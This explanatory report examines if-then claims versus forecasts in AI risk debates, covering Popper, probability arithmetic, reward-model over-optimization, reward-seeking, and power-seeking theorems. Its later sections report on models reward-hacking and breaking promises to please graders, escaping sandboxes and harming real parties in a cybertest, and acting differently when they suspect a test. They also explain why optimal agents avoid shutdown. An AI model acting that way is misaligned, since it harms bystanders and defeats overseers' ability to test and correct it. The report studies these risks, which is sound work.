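# If-then claims and forecasts in arguments about AI risk

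## How an if-then claim differs from a forecast

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence usually combine two kinds of claim. An *if-then claim* (or conditional claim) is a claim that something follows, certainly or with some probability, if a stated condition holds. A *forecast* (or unconditional claim) is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, without any condition. "If a very capable AI system has goals that conflict with people's, it will try to take power from them" is an if-then claim. "AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century" is a forecast. Pessimists and optimists both switch between the two kinds, but a person can accept the first example and reject the second.

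Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, accepts much of the if-then claim without making the forecast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can; alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that catastrophe from misaligned AI was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that no argument he had seen made him expect it. He agreed that developers could easily, by accident, train a system to deceive them, and that steps such as gaining resources help with almost any ambitious goal, good or bad. But he doubted whether training would produce a dangerous goal. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, on tasks that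 might last a week or a month. He therefore expected a system that grabs a high score by the end of the week, and taking over the world would take much longer. Shah said he knew of no argument that ruled out such a habit generalizing to longer projects, but he didn't think that was the natural prediction.

There is no contradiction here. But proving again that ambitious systems have reasons to seek power would not change Shah's mind, because he already believes they do.

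### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher of science Karl Popper drew this distinction in the mid-twentieth century to criticize Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his two forms as "conditional scientific predictions" ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") and "unconditional scientific prophecies" ("Y will take place"). Popper held that scientists deal mostly in the conditional form. One of his examples, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a law that any thread of a certain make will break under more than one pound. We can't infer from the law alone whether any thread will ever break. To conclude that a particular thread will break, we also need to know that it is of that make and that somebody has hung two pounds on it.

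An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an unconditional prophecy as a conditional prediction combined with an existential statement (a statement that the conditions actually hold). Astronomers predict eclipses this way. Popper held that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", meaning that nothing outside interferes, the conditions stay the same, and the same motions repeat. The solar system is unusual in meeting these requirements, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance. Human society meets none of them, so success in predicting eclipses is no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

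Popper also accused historicists, his term for people who think history runs toward a fixed end, of confusing laws with trends. A law covers every case of its kind, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. His example was Marx's trend toward an accumulation of the means of production, which one would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised people to keep trying to imagine circumstances in which a favorite trend would disappear. Technical progress was one of the trends he had in mind, and his advice also applies to any chart on which AI capability climbs year after year. The chart records only what has happened, so anyone who extends it has to add an if-then claim about what keeps capability climbing, and then a claim that those causes will persist.

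The philosopher Richard Hudelson replied that Popper never showed that laws of social development were impossible or unknowable, and that Marx had not confused laws with trends. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since predicting tomorrow's discovery means making it today, and so nobody can predict a history that depends on it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is largely a trick of definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, it is unknown by definition, but people may still predict a good deal about what is coming. This objection seems right, and it matters for AI because it is reasonable to bet that next year's algorithms will be better, even though no one can write them down today. Popper himself left room for predicting that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions," in a 1957 preface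 quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*

The bigger change since Popper is that forecasters now mostly give probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a condition might hold can estimate how likely it is instead of asserting that it holds. This answers the worst of Popper's objection, because she can give an outcome a 20% chance even if the system behind it is less regular than the motion of the planets. But a forecast still combines an if-then claim with a claim that the condition holds, and both now carry uncertainty.

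### The arithmetic

Call the disaster D and the condition A. Then

P(D) = P(D|A) P(A) + P(D|not A) P(not A)

The left-hand side, P(D), is the forecast. On the right-hand side, P(D|A), "the probability of D given A", expresses the if-then claim as a number, and P(A) is the probability of the condition. The rest of the right-hand side covers disasters that happen without A. The formula is a theorem of probability theory, so people only have to argue about the probabilities they put into it.

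Suppose disaster D cannot happen without condition A, so P(D|not A) = 0. One person thinks A is unlikely but dangerous, with P(A) = 0.1 and P(D|A) = 0.5. Another thinks A is as likely as not but mostly harmless, with P(A) = 0.5 and P(D|A) = 0.1. Multiplying these gives both people a 5% chance of disaster. A reader who saw only that figure in a survey would think they agree, though their estimates of P(A) and P(D|A) each differ by a factor of five. If they then learn that A has happened, the first person's estimate of disaster rises to 50% and the second's to 10%, and they want very different things done about it.

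Two people can also agree on an if-then claim and make different forecasts. Suppose both put P(D|A) at 0.5, but one puts P(A) at 0.8 and the other at 0.08. Their forecasts for D are then 40% and 4%. They agree on how dangerous AI would be if A came about, though to an outsider they look like an alarmist and a skeptic arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Because they differ only on how likely A is, more evidence about how A would lead to D would not settle their disagreement.

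The second half of the formula is easy to forget because an argument about AI risk tends to describe one route to disaster. If both people put the chance of disaster without A at 2%, the higher forecast rises only from 40% to 40.4%, while the lower one rises from 4% to about 5.8%. Nearly a third of the lower forecast now comes from routes outside the argument, and the gap between the two forecasts has shrunk from tenfold to about sevenfold. A critic who refutes the route through A has therefore not reduced either forecast to zero.

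### Conditions that nobody states

The "if" part of an if-then claim rarely lists every condition the claim depends on. Scientific laws describe what would happen under ideal conditions, and most have an unstated condition that other things are equal. For example, a match lights when someone strikes it only if other conditions hold, such as dry wood and the presence of oxygen. David Chalmers's argument about AI systems that build better AI systems states this kind of condition explicitly, with the phrase "absent defeaters".

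Clauses such as "other things being equal" are honest and unavoidable, but they can also shield a claim from all evidence. The usual example is the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier used Newton's laws and the odd orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be, and Galle found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet, rather than give up on Newton. An if-then claim about AI can be shielded in the same way if its defenders count every failure as a case where other things weren't equal. They can avoid this by saying in advance which things have to be equal, and then asking how likely that is.

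A *bridging claim* is a further premise needed to get from a mechanism to a forecast, such as the premise that real systems meet the mechanism's assumptions. Popper thought that particular facts would always supply this premise, as in the thread example. Hilary Putnam disagreed. He argued that in at least some cases the bridging claim is itself a general claim, so when a prediction fails, nobody can tell whether the law or the bridging claim was wrong.

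Arguments about AI have bridges of this kind. In a discussion with Shah that a colleague posted under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the colleague stated the classic case for worry in two steps: agents can be very good at pursuing almost any objective, and an agent that is good at pursuing an objective will find it useful to do alarming things along the way. Shah replied that the case was missing a third step, which is that the agents people actually build are optimizing some objective. His colleague answered that people want useful systems, and a system that optimizes nothing wastes resources at random. Shah responded that a system might seem to have a simple goal throughout its training and still do only part of what that goal implies in a new setting, because inside it is a bundle of habits that happened to score well. They were arguing about the bridge, and neither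 man disputed that an agent could be very good at pursuing almost any objective.

The condition in the phrase "by default" is the easiest to lose. A *default claim* is about what happens if nobody intervenes, and people often leave out the "if". In August 2019, while he was still a PhD student at Berkeley, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists", in the words of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. (Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future; many of them work on AI risk.) Bergal shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". A commenter then found the interviewers' original question, which was about whether things would go well without "us doing safety research or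 something like that". The same number was therefore attached to three different conditions, and the outcome also changed, from avoiding extinction to things going well. None of the versions meant that nobody would do anything about safety. Shah was optimistic largely because he expected AI researchers to correct safety problems as they came up.

Later in the same comments, Shah compared his estimate with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 5 given that somebody develops AGI this century. Shah's figure was 1 in 10 assuming no action from longtermists, an assumption Ord did not make. Shah said that if longtermists could halve the risk, his unconditional estimate would be 1 in 20, and very slightly higher given AGI this century. On Ord's condition, the two estimates would then differ by a factor of about four, rather than two.

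Shah thought this was "really not very much", and he had a point. He had also said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90%. Those two answers alone imply risks of 20% and 5%, a fourfold difference.

"By default" can also mean "what one should expect, all things considered", which includes whatever efforts people are going to make. Introducing his interview with Shah for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says that most people in AI safety expect AI to have catastrophically wrong goals "without a massive effort", and that Shah disagrees. Shah does disagree on the main point, because he finds the arguments for expecting such goals too weak. But he is also optimistic partly because he expects developers to see many of the problems coming and deal with them. Someone who expects disaster without a massive effort, but also expects that effort to be made, could end up with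 a forecast close to his.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Default claims have a further difficulty that eclipse predictions don't, because people respond to warnings. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses climate science as an example. If scientists predict severe harm and governments prevent it by cutting emissions in response, the prediction looks wrong. If the scientists allow for that response and publish a milder number, they worry that they will remove the reason to respond. The essay recommends conditional predictions, which state separately how bad things get if nobody acts and how bad they get if people do what they probably will. It also suggests that some of the enormous spread in estimates of AI risk comes from people assuming different amounts of regulation and safety work without saying so.

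An accurate unconditional forecast is usually still possible in such cases, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Suppose the risk would be 30% if forecasters announced zero, and each percentage point they announce scares people into removing half a point. A forecast of 30% would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 15%, but a forecast of 20% would lower it to exactly 20%. Some accurate forecast always exists if the response is smooth, but there may be none if the response comes in a jump. Suppose a government acts only if the official estimate is 10% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Any estimate of 10% or above then makes the risk 2%, and any lower estimate leaves it at 20%, so no published estimate can be accurate. Rules with a trigger point are common enough in public policy, though the reader called cases like this pathological. The if-then claims, that the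 risk is 20% without action and 2% with it, are accurate whichever estimate is published.

A forecast can also help make itself true. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, describes the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief about a situation leads people to act in ways that make it true. A confident forecast that every AI company will race ahead regardless of safety might well give each of them a reason to race.

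P(D|A) is the probability of disaster for someone who *learns* that A happened, which can differ a lot from the probability of disaster if someone *makes* A happen. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, strict regulation cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%; if it is easy, from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that governments mostly regulate when they see trouble, so they do so in 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones. Then someone who learns only that governments have regulated should put the risk at 8.2%, and someone who learns only that they haven't should put it at 5.6%. The first figure is higher because regulation is evidence that AI is hard to control. Yet extending regulation to every case would cut the overall risk from 6.9% to 5.5%, and abolishing it everywhere would raise the risk to 11%.

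Shah's slightly higher estimate given AGI this century needs the same care. His reason was that people would have less time to prepare, which would also be true if a crash program brought AGI forward. But if AGI arrived early without such a push, that would also be evidence about how easy it is to build, and an early arrival caused by a crash program would be much weaker evidence. Statisticians write P(D|do(A)) for the probability of D when someone brings A about, to distinguish it from P(D|A). Anyone who wants to use an if-then claim to choose a policy needs P(D|do(A)).

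### Where the disagreement can go

When two people separate their if-then claims from their forecasts, they may find that they disagree about how likely the condition is, as the pair with forecasts of 40% and 4% do. They can then discuss whether anyone will build a dangerous AI system instead of what one would do. That question calls for different evidence (budgets, technical trends, the behavior of governments) and perhaps different experts.

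Two people may also end up disputing what the condition means. "Without additional intervention" had at least three readings in one interview, and "AGI" has more. Evidence doesn't help until they agree on a reading. When they do, they may find that they never disagreed, or, like Shah and Ord, that they disagree more than their published numbers suggested.

People may also agree on the condition and on the mechanism in the abstract, but disagree about whether the mechanism applies to real systems. Shah disputes the argument from accidental deception on this ground. Experiments can help here, but less than one might hope. Shah takes little comfort from the good behavior of today's models because his original worry was about systems too capable for people to oversee, and he doesn't think those exist yet.

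Whether people dispute an if-then claim or the probability of its condition depends partly on how the claim is phrased. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that companies will build AGI and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. Her forecast of disaster is 8%. She could instead make the condition "companies build AGI *and* it has a long-range goal that conflicts with human interests", give that 8%, and say that disaster is then certain. Her beliefs and her forecast are the same in both versions. An opponent of the first version will attack the step from AGI to disaster, while an opponent of the second will accept that the condition leads to disaster and attack its probability. In the experiments on why forecasters disagree, covered later in this report, researchers therefore have to fix the wording of the condition first.

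## Optimizing an imperfect measure of what people want

Nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, so developers train it on something they can measure. This leads to one of the oldest if-then claims about AI risk: if developers optimize a system hard enough against an imperfect measure of what people want, the system eventually stops getting better at providing what people want, or gets worse at it, while its measured score keeps rising. This is a *mechanistic claim*, an if-then claim backed by an account of how the condition produces the result. "Hard enough" refers to *optimization pressure*, how strongly a process selects for high scores on some measure.

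Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers know of many examples. In one that Clark and Amodei described in 2016, a program learned to get a high score in a racing video game without completing the course.

With language models, the imperfect measure is often a *reward model*. People can't judge every answer a language model gives during training, so developers ask them to compare some pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, its scores may be wrong for answers unlike the ones people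 compared.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of training can go before it backfires. Using real people would have required a huge number of judgments, so they replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

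The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model to raise the score of its answers.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point. Dividing the optimized model's probability of giving an answer by the starting model's probability of giving it produces a ratio, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers the optimized model gives. It is 0 if the two models behave identically. If the optimized model gives only answers from a set that the starting model gave a tenth of the time, and their relative probabilities stay the same, it is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is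 log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model, they fitted this curve for best-of-n sampling:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and this one for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimization improves results at first, and β reflects how quickly that improvement shrinks. Both depend on the optimization method and the proxy.

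Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are round numbers for illustration and not estimates from the experiment. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 1, or about 6 samples, with a gain of 0.5. Two samples are enough for more than two-thirds of that gain. The gain falls to zero at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and with 1,000 samples the answers are worse than the starting model's by about 0.5.

These numbers are very sensitive to β, which shrank smoothly as the proxies got bigger. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the gold score would peak at about 147 samples and the gain wouldn't vanish until about 24 million. Halving β would therefore move the failure from a number of samples that a developer could reach by accident to one that nobody would reach.

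With the original coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in many ways that don't affect its score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. That leaves the if-then claim without a common unit for "hard enough".

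The curves have described later results well. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Some newer methods train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

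Gao and colleagues found no sign that a more capable language model exploits the proxy faster. Their models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But this is weak evidence, because they compared only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

### Why the kind of error matters

Optimizing an imperfect measure does not always lower the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of real improvement, however hard one optimizes. Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than simple noise was involved, because the gold score in their experiments did fall. They attribute the fall mostly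 to answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, the proxy might give longer answers higher scores, and optimization would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the results of optimizing a proxy depend heavily on the size of the rarest errors. They treat the proxy score as the sum of true value and error. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance of a very large one shrinks at least exponentially with its size, as in a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if the chance shrinks more slowly.

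Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the starting model's answers by a million points. Training could make such answers a hundred times more common, or one in ten thousand. The average score would rise by about 100, but the other 9,999 answers in every 10,000 would be no better than before. The KL divergence from the starting model would be less than 0.0004, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 100 would take a KL divergence of at least 5,000. Developers commonly penalize KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. This penalty would easily prevent the rise in the bell-curve case but would do very little to prevent it in the first case.

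Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. With heavy-tailed error, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no more useful. With light-tailed error that is also independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value rise without limit, as long as true value has no ceiling of its own. The same method could therefore succeed with one imperfect measure and fail with another. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that anyone is harmed. The proof for heavy-tailed error shows only that such a model exists. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely move the model far from its starting point, which might still improve it.

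Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with a reward model called Starling, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Then they searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The reward models they tested are small and old now, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, as many real-world quantities do.

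Their theorem implies that true value should keep rising if reward models have light-tailed errors, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall in the earlier experiments. The likely explanation is that the theorem assumes errors are independent of true value, and the errors in the experiments weren't. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of independence is probably normal. In the example of overlong answers, optimization selects the answers that the proxy misjudges.

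The weaker half of the if-then claim, that improvement eventually stops, has firmer support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves in a simplified model that the gain can't exceed an amount proportional to √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization can't add anything, whatever method the developer uses to learn from the data. In the paper's experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that doubling useful optimization requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The largest dataset had 300,000, so the next doubling would need about 90 billion.

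Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that comes closest to making the claim fully general. Apart from trivial cases, the only proxy that nobody can exploit is one that ranks all possible behaviors in the same order as the true objective. Almost every real measure is therefore exploitable in principle, but the result does not show whether training will find the exploit.

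### From the mechanism to a forecast

Forecasting misaligned AI from this mechanism also requires claims that developers will optimize the measure past the point where further optimization gives people less of what they want, that they will fail to correct the measure in time, and that the resulting failure will be dangerous. A chatbot that gives very long answers when people want short ones is over-optimized, for example, but it isn't dangerous.

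Developers have a reason to stop near the peak, since their product gets worse beyond it. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But finding the peak is harder outside the laboratory because developers have no gold model to consult. More human judgments help, though people can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Optimization pressure is also growing, as leading AI companies are scaling up reinforcement learning massively, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

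Correcting the measure can help a great deal. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers periodically collected fresh feedback and trained a new reward model. If each round starts afresh on the same curve and the distances add up, k rounds raise the final gold score by βd log k. With the coefficients from the example above, reinforcement learning against a single reward model has lost all its gains by d = 7.4. Dividing the same distance into four equal rounds leaves a gain of about 5.1, nearly four times the peak with a single reward model. The researchers hadn't tested these assumptions, and they expected them to fail if the rounds became too short. Still, anyone who extends the falling part of the curve assumes that developers will keep using the same flawed measure.

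New feedback only corrects failures that somebody notices. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a failure that could easily go unnoticed, which they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader (the automated process that scores it) will reward, and does that. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, the model behaves identically to a well-aligned one.

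To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents with opposite messages. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after training on those in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

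This is good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model focus more on satisfying its grader. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, which also go through safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. In the 2022 experiments, optimization pushed language models toward outputs that the proxy scored too highly, though the models had no information that there was a proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. By contrast, some of the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about how to satisfy their graders.

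Reward-seeking can spread because reasoning about what the grader will reward can help on almost any task, while a specialized trick is reinforced only on the kind of task where it works. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of task. If there are 10 kinds, a trick that works on one of them has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced, but if there are 1,000 kinds, it has only 10. Reasoning about the grader has up to 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* works through a toy model of this process and concludes that enough variety in training can make such reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

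In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, some at OpenAI and Anthropic, make the argument more formal with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One of their predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is another if-then claim, and it is more useful than "optimization goes wrong eventually" because developers can measure and change how varied their training is.

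Højmark and colleagues also forecast that reward-seeking will increase in future models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that such motivations will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model that exploiting the grader is acceptable during training. A model with good intentions can then score about as well as a reward-seeking one, so training is less likely to favor reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues agree that this helps, but they cite evidence that it can still have unwanted effects in other settings. The two groups largely agree on the mechanism and differ mainly over how well the countermeasures will work.

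### Whether the failure is dangerous

A reward-seeking model might pursue only a good grade on its current task, much as Shah expects. Højmark and colleagues worry about what such a model does when no grader is present or the grader is easy to fool, and they suggest that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the grading. The theorems in the next section address the separate question of whether ambitious systems in general have reasons to seek power.

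Some recent failures have gone beyond bad answers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. This is the kind of behavior one would expect from a system that prioritizes a target over the instructions around it. But a model might overstep for other reasons, so the count alone can't show that over-optimization was the cause.

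Developers respond to failures like these, and the next models did better in tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the improvement in November. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI system can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

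That is a twelvefold drop, but newer models don't always stay inside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks with something helpful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave there much less often than earlier ones did. Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduce how often models reach outside by up to 96%.

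Anthropic's own forecast didn't improve along with the test results. With Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating.

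Models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which is one reason for caution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators judged Mythos 5.2 to have noticed a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

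For test awareness alone to explain the drop from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios. This rough calculation assumes that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5. A rate of 43% is far too low, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Both rates come from other tests, and considering a possibility isn't the same as acting on it. Much of the improvement seems likely to be real, but these figures can't establish how much.

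Reward-seeking makes this harder to settle. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized even the conflict between grader and user as a test, and one sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. When a model knows it is being tested, one would expect good behavior whether it is well aligned or seeking reward.

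## Theorems about power-seeking and arguments that count possible goals

A model whose only goal is a high score could still benefit from controlling the computer that does the scoring. More generally, some of the same means are useful for very different goals. A system has to keep running whether its goal is to cure a disease or to calculate digits of pi, and more money and computing power would help with both. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and most arguments that AI systems will try to take power from people start from it.

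The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, people cannot infer a system's final goal from its intelligence, but instrumental convergence would still let them predict some of its behavior. Bostrom expected systems with a wide range of goals to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. Later writers mostly group these behaviors as power-seeking.

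Bostrom's definition combines two claims. The first is that having certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, even for people. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

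The claim that power is useful is trivially true under some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without costs. Gallow notes that costless birthday candles are useful in the same sense, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will collect them. An argument about what AI will do therefore needs the claim that AI will pursue power.

### What the theorem proves

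Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned part of the argument into mathematics. Its co-authors include Rohin Shah, whose doubts about the forecast appear at the start of this report.

They used a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states and rules for how each action moves the agent between them. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects as much reward over time as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ below 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

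Suppose an agent has two actions. "Stop" leads to a single end state, Off. "Go" leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three end states, X, Y or Z. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter. It should stop only if Off has the highest reward of the four end states.

Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and X, Y or Z gets it in the other 18. Going is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the assignments.

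Turner and colleagues base the claim that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open on a count. They take a reward function, consider every version made by reassigning the same rewards among the states, and count the versions that favor each action. Whatever the starting rewards, most versions favor keeping options open. The count gives every version equal weight, though a footnote in the paper acknowledges that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

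The same example illustrates their definition of power, which is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 from Off. From the junction it can expect the largest of three such numbers, which averages 3/4. The full definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

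V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Under the theorem's symmetry condition, the options that follow one action must "contain a copy" of the options that follow the other. This means that swapping the names of some states turns everything the agent could do after the second action into part of what it could do after the first, as swapping Off with X does in the example. Exact copies are rare when every step counts. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, only the places where it can end up have to match, so many more environments meet the condition. Models often represent shutdown as a single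 state with no way out. If there are other places to end up, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to avoid shutdown.

Optimal agents don't seek power in every environment, though. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one road leads to three end states and a shorter road leads to only two of them. The longer road gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent with even a slight preference for getting its reward sooner should take the longer road only if the best end state is the one the shorter road misses, which happens a third of the time.

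### From reward functions to trained networks

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorem is an if-then claim with an unusually precise condition. A forecast also requires claims about real environments, how well AI systems optimize, and which goals they end up with.

Some environments do not meet the condition. One example is a model of a chatbot that can only write text, where the state is the whole conversation so far and the conversation never ends. Every message leaves equally many possible continuations, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one message rather than another. The theorem might favor some messages if the model also included the company that can switch the chatbot off, but someone would have to argue that this larger model has the right symmetries.

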